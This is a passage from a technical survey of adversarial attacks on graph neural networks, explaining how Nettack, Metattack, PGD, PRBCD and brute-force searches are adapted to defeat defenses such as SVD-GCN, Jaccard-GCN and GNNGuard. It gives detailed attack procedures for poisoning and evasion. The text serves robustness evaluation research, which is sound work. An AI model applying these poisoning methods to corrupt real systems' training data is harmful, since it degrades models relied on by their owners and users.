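The last column shows LowBlow, an attack that Entezari and colleagues designed against their own defense, SVD-GCN. Few researchers attacked their own defenses at the time. LowBlow starts from Nettack's matrix of changes, replaces some of its strongest patterns with the corresponding patterns of the clean graph, and adds the result to the clean graph. On Citeseer, SVD-GCN's accuracy under LowBlow was roughly half its accuracy under Nettack.

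LowBlow rightly aims to put the change where the approximation will keep it, but it does not check which changes would harm the defended model. The patterns it copies already exist in the clean graph, so adding them again roughly doubles their strength, whether or not this hurts the target. It can also remove all the edges that Nettack chose, because edge changes at a single node form a matrix with only two nonzero singular values, and LowBlow may replace both of the corresponding patterns.

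Mujkanovic and colleagues also point out that the sum is a dense matrix of fractional values, which no attacker could produce by adding or deleting a few edges. LowBlow therefore violates the test's constraints, yet it did less damage than the adaptive attacks they later ran within the budget.

Entezari and colleagues dismissed the threat from LowBlow because, they argued, a defender would notice the attack. The attacked graph failed a statistical test that compared its distribution of neighbor counts with the original graph's. When they allowed only edges that passed the test, the changes moved back to the small singular values and the defense worked again. They concluded that unnoticeable attacks in general affect the small singular values.

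That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which came from restricting one attack that had never searched for a better option. The test was also extremely strict. Its threshold, which Entezari and colleagues took from the Nettack paper, would reject 95% of pairs of graphs whose neighbor counts came from the same distribution, so failing the test is weak evidence that anyone would notice the attack. A real defender may also have no clean copy of the graph to compare against.

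### Designing and testing a defense on the same attack

Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN rely on different properties of a graph, but they were developed in the same way. For each defense, the designers examined the edges that Nettack had added, found a property that set those edges apart, built a filter around it, and tested the filter against Nettack. A good result was therefore likely, provided the filter worked as intended.

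Mujkanovic and colleagues describe this as a common pattern and note that an attacker can simply limit the search to edges that the filter lets through. *GPromptShield* (2026) makes the same point about defenses that rely on any single property of adversarial edges. It also describes a proposed solution, a detector that learns to recognize any edges unlike those of the original graph. But that detector trains on edges generated by attacks, so it also needs to be tested with edges chosen to fool it.

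The original observations were correct, since attacks on a GCN do favor dissimilar nodes. The mistake was to assume that every harmful attack must share this property of the attacks that existed at the time.

### Why transferred attacks lose strength

A transferred attack can do less damage than the best attack on the defended model for several reasons, and these reasons have different implications for the defense.

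The defense may remove the edges that the surrogate ranked highest. This is a real improvement if the surviving edges are far less harmful, but not if they are nearly as harmful, as in the toy example in the first section. A transfer test can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't include attacks that use the surviving edges.

The filter also removes part of the attack's budget. Suppose Nettack makes five changes to a node and the filter deletes four of the added edges. The defended model then faces only one change, but the paper reports its accuracy at a budget of five and compares it with an undefended GCN that faces all five. This comparison would make the defense look better even if both models were equally sensitive to each change that reached them.

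An experiment by Mujkanovic and colleagues helps to isolate this effect. They kept Nettack's surrogate but adjusted its edge scores for each defense. Against Jaccard-GCN, Nettack skipped any edge that the filter would delete. Against SVD-GCN, it lowered the scores of edges that the approximation would mostly erase. These small changes made Nettack much stronger against both defenses.

The remaining cause is a mismatch between the models. Even if the defense lets every edge through, the defended model may have learned different weights or may combine information from neighboring nodes differently, so an edge that misleads the surrogate has little effect on it. The evidence for this is mixed. When Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the surrogate's weights in Nettack with the defended model's own, the attack rarely improved. Zügner and colleagues had earlier found that Nettack could still do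 significant damage to a GCN when the surrogate saw only the 10% of the graph closest to the target.

Weights mattered much more for ProGNN, a defense that learns a cleaned-up graph while it trains. Mujkanovic and colleagues computed an evasion attack on one trained copy and used the changed graph to poison another. The attack was effective only if both copies started from the same random seed. Searching for the attack over several copies trained with different seeds largely solved the problem. The original attack was overfitted to one set of weights, so its failure on another copy showed little about ProGNN's robustness.

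In the Nettack experiments, the Column Network results show a mismatch between the surrogate and the target model, although the Column Network was not proposed as a defense. Under attack on PolBlogs, the GCN classified 6% of the target nodes correctly and the Column Network classified 47% correctly. If a researcher had presented the Column Network as a new defense, these results would have looked like a 41-point improvement.

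Ngo and colleagues' results suggest how much these causes together can weaken an attack. They allowed a single edge change per node and compared an undefended GCN with GNNGuard, which reduces the influence of dissimilar neighbors. The table gives the percentage of initially correct nodes that each model misclassified in their evasion tests. PR-BCD is a gradient-based attack designed for large graphs, and L1D-RND is their simple baseline, which uses only node degrees and features.

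| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 6.3 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 28.1 | 4.7 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 34.5 | 3.1 |

Nettack and PR-BCD did at least about twice as much damage as the baseline on the GCN, but their advantage almost disappeared on GNNGuard, where PR-BCD did worse than the baseline on Citeseer. The differences in the GNNGuard columns are well within the variation between runs. Searching on a surrogate gained the attacker almost nothing over a simple rule there, so the GNNGuard results are about as informative as a test with no search.

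Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and found only marginal differences. Strong defenses could explain this result, but so could the use of an unmodified white-box attack, because a hard filter can hide useful edges from a gradient-based search even when the attacker has the right model.

### What carries over between models

An attack optimized on one undefended model can do as much damage to a model with a different architecture, or more. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) studies an attack whose damage appears when a model unlearns part of its training data, which means removing that data's influence on the model. The attacker optimizes the attack on a two-layer GCN. It was about as effective on SGC and more effective on a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbor. On Cora, the GAT's accuracy fell to near random. The paper attributes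 the transfer to weaknesses in message passing, the general process by which GNNs combine information from neighbors.

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* offers a more exact explanation, though for attacks on node features. It uses the same linearized GCN as Nettack and shows that, if features can take any value, an optimal change to the feature matrix is

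$$\Delta X^\star = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\|\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\|}\; w_1^\top$$

where $\gamma$ limits the total squared size of the change and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The fraction sets how much to change each node, in proportion to the square root of its neighbor count. It depends only on the graph, so an attacker can calculate it without any model. The vector $w_1$ is the direction in feature space that the trained weights amplify most, and it is the only part that has to come from a surrogate.

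The attack should therefore transfer to the extent that the target model shares this direction. On graphs with continuous features, it kept 97% to 104% of its effectiveness when transferred to four other architectures. Replacing either of the two parts with a random one reduced the damage by a factor of four to five.

Edge attacks have no equally simple solution, but Nettack's formula has a similar structure. The matrix $\hat A^2$ comes from the graph alone, and only the table $XW$ depends on training. Two undefended GCNs have the same $\hat A^2$ and probably learn similar tables, so mostly the same edges should be harmful to both. A defense that filters or approximates the graph changes $\hat A^2$, which an attacker could otherwise compute directly from the graph. This may be why Nettack gained little from the defended model's weights but a lot from knowing which edges the defense would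 remove.

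## How an adaptive attack searches for damaging edges

Researchers working on image classifiers encountered the problem of weak tests several years before graph researchers did. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten of the methods they examined for detecting images altered slightly to fool a classifier. One method retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra class for altered images. It caught 98.5% of the images that Carlini and Wagner had computed on the unprotected classifier. When they computed the images on the protected classifier instead, the attack succeeded every time and needed only about 10% more distortion.

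A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, circumvented seven of nine defenses accepted at one machine learning conference. They found that some defenses made the usual gradient-based searches fail without removing the harmful images they were looking for. Adaptive attacks then became the standard test for image classifiers, but many were still incomplete. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

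Attacking a graph is difficult in a way that attacking an image is not, because an edge is either present or absent, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount and follow the gradient as they could with a pixel. Researchers have developed several methods for handling this, all of which can search on the defended model itself, but a tester still has to fit the method to the defense to make the attack adaptive.

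### Projected gradient descent

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, brought projected gradient descent (PGD) to graphs. They gave every pair of nodes a number $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, the probability of changing that pair. A change adds the edge if it is missing and deletes it if it exists, so the graph during the search is

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij} + (1 - 2A_{ij})\,p_{ij}$$

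With $p_{ij} = 0.3$, a missing edge becomes an edge of weight 0.3 and an existing edge drops to 0.7. This is a relaxation, which replaces yes-or-no edges with continuous values. A GCN can process fractional weights because its layers only multiply and add them, so the loss has a gradient for every pair. The attack then works as follows:

1. Set all the probabilities to zero, or start from the result of another attack.
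2. Run the model on the fractional graph and compute the gradient of the attacker's loss for every pair.
3. Move each probability a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the probabilities now add up to more than the budget $\Delta$, project them back to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 200 times.
6. Draw several ordinary graphs by changing each pair with its final probability, and keep the graph within the budget that has the highest loss.

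The projection finds the closest set of probabilities that respects the budget. Xu and colleagues proved that it amounts to subtracting one number $\mu$ from every probability and clipping the results to the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_{ij} \leftarrow \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ p_{ij} - \mu)\big), \qquad \text{with } \mu \text{ chosen so that } \sum_{i<j} p_{ij} = \Delta$$

Suppose the budget is two changes and a gradient step has produced the values 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Clipping them to [0, 1] would leave a total of 2.6, which is over budget. Subtracting $\mu = 0.25$ from each value before clipping gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 2. The algorithm finds $\mu$ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

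The projection makes the pairs compete. A pair that gains little from the gradient loses $\mu$ in every round and eventually falls to zero, even if it gained a lot early on. Unlike a greedy attack such as Nettack, PGD can therefore undo an early choice. It also recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it relies less on a single gradient to predict the effect of changing a whole edge.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on an undefended GCN whose weights stayed fixed. The table gives the percentage of test nodes that the GCN misclassified after changes to 5% of the edges. The greedy attack changes one edge at a time according to the gradient.

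| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Metattack | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD | 28.0 | 36.0 |

On Cora, PGD raised the error rate by 9.8 points, while DICE, which makes mostly random changes, raised it by 0.7. Metattack did poorly here partly because it is a poisoning attack and this GCN was already trained.

PGD's last step, which draws a graph at random from the edge probabilities, can lose much of what the search gained. The toy node from the first section has four neighbors at +1 and a budget of two edges. PGD might assign a probability of 0.2 to each of ten candidates at −3. In the fractional graph they contribute −6, so the total is −2 and the prediction flips. But a random draw flips the node within the budget only if it contains exactly two of the ten edges, which happens about 30% of the time. A tester who drew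 only one graph would usually conclude that the attack had failed, even though 20 draws would almost certainly include a successful graph.

Xu and colleagues drew 20 graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues drew 100 and made sure all of them stayed within the budget. More draws don't help if the fractional graph does damage in a way that no ordinary graph can reproduce, so *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) recommends monitoring the error that the relaxation introduces.

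### Searching in random blocks

PGD stores a probability and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler and colleagues estimate that attacking PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, this way takes around 20 GB of memory. The full adjacency matrix of their largest graph, with 111 million nodes, would take 49 million GB.

Their solution, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PRBCD), works on a small random selection of pairs at a time:

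1. Choose a block of $b$ random pairs and set their probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step for the pairs in the block only, and project the result back to the budget.
3. Keep the pairs with positive probabilities and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, replace the half with the lowest probabilities.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and refine the probabilities with smaller and smaller steps.
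5. Draw ordinary graphs from the probabilities, as in PGD.

The extra memory now depends on $b$ rather than on the number of pairs in the graph. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives typical settings of 500,000 pairs per block, or three million for ogbn-arxiv, with 400 rounds of replacement and 100 of refinement. The ogbn-arxiv graph has about 169,000 nodes and more than 14 billion pairs. Even if every replacement round used a completely new block, the search would cover no more than about 8% of those pairs.

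The search can still work because it needs a good set of edges, not the single best one. If one pair in a thousand is very harmful, 8% of the node pairs in ogbn-arxiv include more than a million harmful ones, far more than an attack with any realistic budget would use. On Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues changed 10% of the edges and lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5% with PRBCD and to 66.2% with PGD, so searching in blocks did not weaken the attack on this graph. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though extra rounds could make up for small blocks. Training a model on ogbn-arxiv and attacking it took less than two minutes in total.

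Geisler and colleagues also compared a single-node version of PRBCD with SGA, an attack that chooses its edges on an SGC surrogate. On ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of a quarter of each target node's neighbors, PRBCD run directly on a GCN flipped the predictions for 92% of the target nodes, while SGA flipped 58%. They take this as evidence for attacking the model directly. But part of the gap must have another cause, because PRBCD also beat SGA by 91% to 83% on SGC itself, where the surrogate matches the attacked model. SGA searches only a small part of the graph for edges, which may explain the difference on SGC.

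Mujkanovic and colleagues used PRBCD on ogbn-arxiv to test a version of Jaccard-GCN's filter made for continuous features. The filter gave some protection against a transferred attack, but this apparent advantage disappeared when they ran PRBCD on the defended model, whose accuracy was slightly lower than that of an undefended GCN. They used only one random seed, so the small difference between the two models means little.

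### Greedy brute force

An attacker targeting a single node does not need gradients. The greedy brute force attack of Mujkanovic and colleagues tests every edge change that involves the target or one of its neighbors. For each test, it changes the edge, runs the full defended model, records the loss and restores the edge. It then makes the change that gave the highest loss and repeats the search on the new graph until the model's prediction for the target changes or the budget runs out.

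The candidates cover most of what can affect the prediction, because all the models Mujkanovic and colleagues studied pass information along two steps. A target with four neighbors in a graph of 2,485 nodes has about 12,400 candidates, so a budget of four changes takes about 50,000 runs of the model. That is practical for a small GCN but not for every defense. They skipped the attack on Soft-Median-GDC because each run of that model took too much computation.

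Brute force works without modification on any model that returns scores. If a filter deletes an added edge, the scores don't change, so the attack picks a different edge. Brute force also measures the effect of each whole edge exactly, so it has no relaxation error.

A greedy search is weak because it looks only one change ahead. Suppose a model classifies a node by the sign of its neighbors' median score, and the target has two neighbors at +1. Adding a neighbor at −3 leaves the median at +1, and so does adding one at 0, so the attack may pick the neighbor at 0. Adding two neighbors at −3 would bring the median to −1 and flip the node, but an attack that starts with the neighbor at 0 can't flip it within a budget of two edges.

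### Poisoning through the training run

A poisoning attack changes both the trained model's input graph and the weights that training produces. PGD on a trained model accounts only for the change to the graph, while Metattack, by Zügner and Günnemann, accounts for both by differentiating through the whole training run.

Suppose training starts from weights $\theta_0$ and takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$:

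$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

The attacker wants to know how the loss after the last step depends on the graph. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta_T, A)}{dA} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

The first term is the gradient that an evasion attack would use. The second measures how the graph changes the final weights and how those weights change the loss. Differentiating the training step gives $d\theta_T/dA$ one step at a time, starting from $d\theta_0/dA = 0$:

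$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \left(I - \eta\,\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\ell_{\text{train}}\right)\frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \eta\,\nabla^2_{A\theta}\,\ell_{\text{train}}$$

The last term is the direct effect of the graph on the current training step, and the term before it carries forward the effects of all earlier steps. In practice, software computes the full derivative, called the meta-gradient, by working backward through the recorded training run.

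Metattack uses the meta-gradient $g_{uv}$ of each pair to calculate a score:

$$S(u,v) = g_{uv}\,(1 - 2A_{uv})$$

The factor in brackets is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, because deleting an edge lowers its entry in the matrix. Metattack makes the change with the highest score, retrains from new random weights, and repeats. A 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 253 changes, so the attack needs 253 training runs, each of which had 100 steps in the original experiments.

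Zügner and Günnemann assumed that the attacker does not know the test labels. The strongest version of Metattack therefore first trains a model and uses its predictions as stand-in labels. Not having the true labels did not weaken the attack much, since using them did more damage to a GCN on PolBlogs but less on Cora-ML.

In their experiments, with 5% of the edges changed, Metattack raised a GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%. A version that ignored the second term, the effect of the graph on the weights, raised it only to 17.2%, less than the 18.0% DICE reached.

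They also changed 25% of the edges and measured the effects on training and prediction separately. A GCN with weights from the clean graph scored 85% on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. With weights from the poisoned graph, it scored only 52% on the clean graph. The poisoned edges did nearly all their damage by producing bad weights, so a graph from Metattack is a poor test of a model that is already trained.

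Computing the meta-gradient takes a lot of memory because the software has to store every training step. Zügner and Günnemann found that the attack still did significant damage when they differentiated through only ten steps. They also tried adding up ordinary gradients along the training run, which avoids second derivatives and needs much less memory. They tested three versions of this shortcut, and the two they kept for their main comparison produced error rates of 20.7% and 21.8% on Cora-ML.

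Metattack is greedy, so it can't take back a bad choice. Mujkanovic and colleagues combined its gradient with the PGD search in an attack they call Meta-PGD. In each round, Meta-PGD trains the model on the fractional graph, computes the meta-gradient for all the probabilities, takes a step and projects back to the budget. At the end, it samples ordinary graphs, as PGD does. The search sometimes got stuck when it started from zero, so they often started it with edges from a successful attack on another model. On a GCN, they also used a tenth of the learning rate they used for PGD and limited the size of the gradients.

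Xu and colleagues proposed a method that requires less computation. It alternates between updating the weights and updating the edges, without differentiating through training. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that this is even weaker than running an evasion attack and then training a new model on the resulting graph.

### The attacker's loss

All of these searches need a loss to maximize. Accuracy itself won't work for a gradient search, because it stays constant until a prediction flips and then jumps. Many attacks have used cross-entropy instead, the loss that usually trains the model. If the model gives the true class $y$ a probability $p_y$ and a score $z_y$ before the softmax, the main options for one node are

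$$\text{CE} = -\log p_y, \qquad \text{LM} = \max_{c \ne y} z_c - z_y, \qquad \text{TLM} = \tanh(\text{LM})$$

The logit margin (LM), like Nettack's loss, is positive when the node is misclassified. The tanh margin (TLM), which Geisler and colleagues proposed for global attacks, maps the LM to the range from −1 to 1.

Cross-entropy can mislead an attacker even on a single node. If the model gives the true class a probability of 40% and two other classes 30% each, the cross-entropy is 0.92 and the prediction is correct. If it gives the true class 45% and one other class 55%, the cross-entropy falls to 0.80, but the prediction is wrong. The logit margin, which Mujkanovic and colleagues used for local attacks, ranks the two cases correctly.

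In a global attack, the larger problem is how to divide one budget among many nodes. In a two-class example with three nodes, one is already misclassified, one is narrowly correct and one is confidently correct. In the table, the lead is the true class's score minus the other class's. One added edge lowers a node's lead by 1 if it is spent on either of the first two nodes and by 1.2 if it is spent on the third. The last three columns show how much each loss rises if the attacker spends the edge on that node.

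| Node | Lead before | Lead after | CE | LM | TLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already wrong | −2.0 | −3.0 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Narrowly correct | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Confidently correct | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 1.20 | 0.01 |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy uses the edge on the node that is already misclassified, which leaves accuracy unchanged. A second edge on that node would raise the loss by 0.97, so an attacker with ten edges would use them all there. With the logit margin, the attacker chooses the confident node, whose prediction doesn't flip, so accuracy is again unchanged. Only the tanh margin leads the attacker to the narrowly correct node, which lowers accuracy.

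Geisler and colleagues saw the same pattern in real attacks. On PubMed, PGD with cross-entropy used much of its budget of 1% of the edges on nodes that the model already misclassified. In some runs the loss kept rising while accuracy recovered almost to its clean level. The next table gives the accuracy of an undefended GCN on Cora-ML, which was 82.7% before the attack. Masked cross-entropy counts only the nodes that the model still classifies correctly.

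| Loss | PGD, 1% budget | PGD, 10% budget | Greedy, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.5 | 72.0 | 73.6 |
| Logit margin | 81.6 | 73.3 | 69.6 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 80.8 | 73.6 | 64.1 |
| Tanh margin | 79.7 | 66.2 | 65.3 |

At the 1% budget, changing the loss from cross-entropy to the tanh margin raised the damage from 1.2 to 3.0 points, with the same model and search method. A tester who used cross-entropy would have overstated the robustness of this undefended GCN.

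Masked cross-entropy was the best loss for the greedy attack, but with PGD at the 10% budget it did worse than ordinary cross-entropy. Geisler and colleagues attribute this to the projection step. Once a node is misclassified, it drops out of the masked loss, and the edges that caused the error stop gaining probability. The projection still subtracts $\mu$ from them in every round, so their probabilities fall until the node is classified correctly again, and its prediction can keep switching. The tanh margin avoids this because it still rewards pushing a node a little way past the boundary.

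The tanh margin isn't always the best loss. It gives almost no reward for the first few edge changes against a confident node, even if the budget is large enough to flip that node eventually. On ogbn-arxiv, a loss that puts more weight on confident nodes became slightly stronger than the tanh margin once the budget passed 7.5% of the edges. The best loss for attacking a surrogate can also differ from the best one for attacking a defended model. When Geisler and colleagues transferred 10% PGD attacks from a GCN to Soft-Median-GDC, cross-entropy lowered the defended model's accuracy to 74.5%, while the tanh margin lowered it to 75.8%.

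### Which searches did the most damage

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran these methods against a GCN and seven defenses on Cora-ML and Citeseer, adapting the methods where necessary. For global attacks, they counted how often each method produced the lowest accuracy, and for local attacks, how often it flipped a node's prediction with the fewest changes.

| Type of attack | Usually strongest | Other results |
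|---|---|---|
| Global evasion | PGD | Metattack and Meta-PGD were unsuitable |
| Global poisoning | Meta-PGD and Metattack | Reusing edges from evasion attacks worked surprisingly well |
| Local | Greedy brute force | PGD was close behind, and PGD or Nettack sometimes won |

Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, but not on every defense. In the local attacks, several methods tied for most of the target nodes, so counting wins can make brute force's lead look larger than it is. In the global attacks, the tanh margin and a similar margin based on probabilities beat the other loss functions in almost all cases.

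They also tried a fast method that computes the gradient once and changes all the highest-ranked edges together. It was weak against every defense except SVD-GCN. The greedy attack in Geisler and colleagues' experiments, which recomputed the gradient after each edge change, did much better and slightly outperformed PGD on Cora-ML. Both results are consistent with the idea that a single gradient poorly predicts the combined effect of hundreds of changes.

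Metattack's strength depends heavily on the optimizer it differentiates through. GCNs usually train with Adam, which rescales each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradients. Metattack was nearly always weaker when Mujkanovic and colleagues differentiated through training with Adam than when they used plain gradient descent. With Adam, it was even weaker than attacks that reused edges from an evasion search and did not account for training. One possible reason is that Adam's rescaling hides or distorts the effect of a small change to the graph, which makes the meta-gradient less useful for choosing edges.

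A tester who copied the defender's training procedure exactly would therefore have found a weaker attack than one who simplified it. Simplifying it is legitimate as long as the tester measures final accuracy on the complete defense, trained as usual on the poisoned graph.

All the methods in the table except brute force and Nettack also depend on useful gradients from the target model, and some models don't provide them. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that looks up a learned value for the number of steps between two nodes. It has entries for two steps and for three, but none for a path that includes 0.3 of an edge. PGD and PRBCD cannot run on such a model until the attacker replaces the lookup with a continuous version.

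## Fitting attacks to particular defenses and architectures

If a model has no gradients, the attack software often stops with an error, so the tester knows something needs fixing. The failure is more misleading when the search runs normally on a defended model but follows useless gradients. The search then chooses edges poorly, the model stays accurate, and the result looks like robustness.

### Why a standard search can fail on a fragile model

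Many defenses contain a hard cutoff, which can give an edge a gradient of zero even if adding the complete edge would do great damage. Suppose a target node has four neighbors that each score +1 and have a weight of 0.8, and the model adds up the weighted scores of only the four connections with the largest weights. The total is 3.2, so the prediction is positive. PGD starts a new edge, to a node that scores −3, at weight 0. Raising that weight to 0.01 doesn't change the total, because the model still leaves out the fifth-largest connection. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD never raises the weight. But a complete edge has a weight of 1, which pushes one of the old neighbors out of the top four and makes the prediction negative, with a total of 3 × 0.8 − 3 = −0.6.

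A zero gradient can also be correct. If a filter deletes an edge because of the two nodes' features, and the attacker can't change features, then the edge has no effect even at full weight. The tester has to work out whether the zero gradient is correct before deciding whether to change the attack.

Other components have a gradient that is too large or too erratic to follow. For example, the slope of $1/x$ at $x = 0.001$ is minus one million. If a defense divides by a number that small for one node, the pairs involving that node can dominate the update, and the search uses its budget on them whether or not changing them does any harm.

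### A procedure in six steps

Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven widely cited defenses, and their paper sets out the procedure they arrived at:

1. Work out how the defense operates. It may clean the graph before training, add terms to the training loss or change the network's layers.
2. Try simple attacks first, such as edges transferred from a closely related model or the greedy brute force search.
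3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model. A fast attack that needs only one gradient is useful for trying out ideas. PGD can follow, or Metattack and Meta-PGD for poisoning.
4. Repair the gradients. This may mean changing a setting to keep the calculation stable, replacing a component with a smoother one, or removing it.
5. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets stronger, such as the logit margin for a single node or the tanh margin for the whole test set.
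6. Tune the attack's own settings, including the number of steps, the learning rate and the optimizer.

Step 4 usually takes the most thought. The attacker searches on a modified version of the defense, but Mujkanovic and colleagues always restore every component before measuring accuracy. A poor replacement can therefore weaken the attack, but it can't make the defense look more fragile than it is.

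### SVD-GCN: predicting which edges survive

Both greedy and gradient attacks work poorly against SVD-GCN, which trains a GCN on a low-rank approximation of the graph. The greedy attack Nettack wastes budget on edges that the approximation mostly erases. Gradient attacks fail because the singular value decomposition and its gradients are very sensitive to small changes in the matrix.

The adjacency matrix is symmetric, so the patterns that the approximation keeps correspond to its $r$ leading eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_r$, those whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values. A small change $\delta A$ to the matrix tilts eigenvector $v_i$ toward another eigenvector $v_j$ by approximately

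$$\frac{v_j^\top\,\delta A\,v_i}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}$$

If the two eigenvalues are 5.00 and 4.99, dividing by their difference magnifies the change 100 times. If they are equal, the gradient is undefined. Foth and colleagues, who encountered the same problem with graph transformers, add that software can choose the sign of each eigenvector arbitrarily.

Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided differentiating the decomposition. They wrote the attacked graph as $A + \delta A$, where $A$ is the clean graph and $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes. The approximation of $A$ stays fixed during the search, so they only needed to estimate how much of each change would remain after the approximation.

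Their estimate comes from geometry. Each row of $A$ is a point in a space with one axis per node, and the approximation projects these points onto the $r$-dimensional subspace that the leading eigenvectors span. Adding an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ moves point $i$ one unit along axis $j$, and point $j$ one unit along axis $i$. The projection matrix is

$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top$$

Its diagonal entry $P_{jj}$ is the share of a move along axis $j$ that remains on that axis after the projection. The share is 1 if the axis lies inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. An edge involves one move along each of two axes, so its weight is the average of the two shares:

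$$W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}$$

During the search, they replaced the low-rank approximation (LRA) of the attacked graph with

$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The right-hand side is a fixed matrix plus a weighted sum of the attacker's changes, so its gradient is stable. The gradient for each pair is now the harm that a change in that entry would do to the GCN, multiplied by the share of the change that survives.

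The diagonal entries of $P$ add up to $r$. Mujkanovic and colleagues used rank 50, and their version of Cora-ML has 2,485 nodes, so the average share is about 0.02. By this estimate, an edge between two typical nodes keeps only 2% of its strength. But the leading eigenvectors usually have a few large entries, so a few nodes have much higher shares, which is why the choice of edge matters so much. An edge between nodes with shares of 0.9 and 0.7 would keep 80% of its strength.

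The replacement is only a rough guide because it leaves out the smaller changes that a new edge causes elsewhere in the approximated matrix and relies on the leading eigenvectors keeping roughly the same direction. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that they did in practice, and reason that changes along the leading eigenvectors should reinforce them. They also describe the adjacency matrix as positive semi-definite, which is impossible for a graph with edges but no self-loops, though the method requires only symmetry.

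The same weights improved the attacks that do not use gradients. Nettack's scores can be negative, so multiplying them by $W$ would favor some useless edges. For example, a score of −1 would rise to −0.02 for an edge that keeps 2% of its strength. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead added $\log W_{ij}$ to the score, which lowers it by about 0.2 for an edge with a weight of 0.8 and by about 3.9 for one with a weight of 0.02. In the brute force attack, they tried edges in descending order of weight and skipped those with weights below 0.2. With rank 50, at most 250 nodes can have a share of 0.2 or more, and every edge that passes must touch at least one of them.

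The successful attacks on SVD-GCN connected nodes that have very many neighbors, which tend to be the nodes that the leading eigenvectors represent. They also changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on an undefended GCN did. Even on the undefended GCN, Mujkanovic and colleagues found effective attacks that changed large singular values, so harmful edges don't reliably follow the pattern in Nettack's edges that inspired SVD-GCN.

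### The other six defenses

**Jaccard-GCN** required the least adaptation of the attacks. It deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features before training, and changing edges cannot alter those features, so the zero gradient on filtered edges is correct. PGD and the other gradient attacks could therefore run unmodified. Mujkanovic and colleagues only had to restrict Nettack to edges that pass the filter, and they did the same in the brute force attack to save time. The resulting edges joined nodes with some features in common, but they were no more likely to join nodes of the same class than edges from attacks on an undefended GCN. This suggests that word overlap is a poor way to detect links between papers from different classes.

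**GNNGuard** also relies on similarity, but it recalculates it at every layer. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, designed it for poisoning attacks and measured how similar two connected nodes $u$ and $v$ are by the cosine of the angle between their hidden vectors:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}$$

The defense divides each similarity by the sum over the node's neighbors, so that more similar neighbors get more weight, and prunes suspicious-looking edges. It then blends each layer's weights with those of the previous layer, because pruning many edges at once could destabilize training. The published code differs from the paper in several ways, and Mujkanovic and colleagues mostly followed the code, which switches off the paper's learned pruning rule. Their version removes edges with a similarity below 0.1.

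The division caused the first problem, because dividing by a very small sum produces enormous gradients. The defense divides by 1 instead only when the sum is below $10^{-6}$, so Mujkanovic and colleagues raised that limit to $10^{-2}$ during the attack. The second problem was that the original code placed the hard cutoff where it suppressed gradients that the attack needed, so they moved it. The strongest attacks on GNNGuard then linked nodes with very similar features, presumably so that the similarity check wouldn't reduce the weights of the new edges. These attacks also deleted more edges than attacks on most other models, and a similarity rule can't restore deleted edges.

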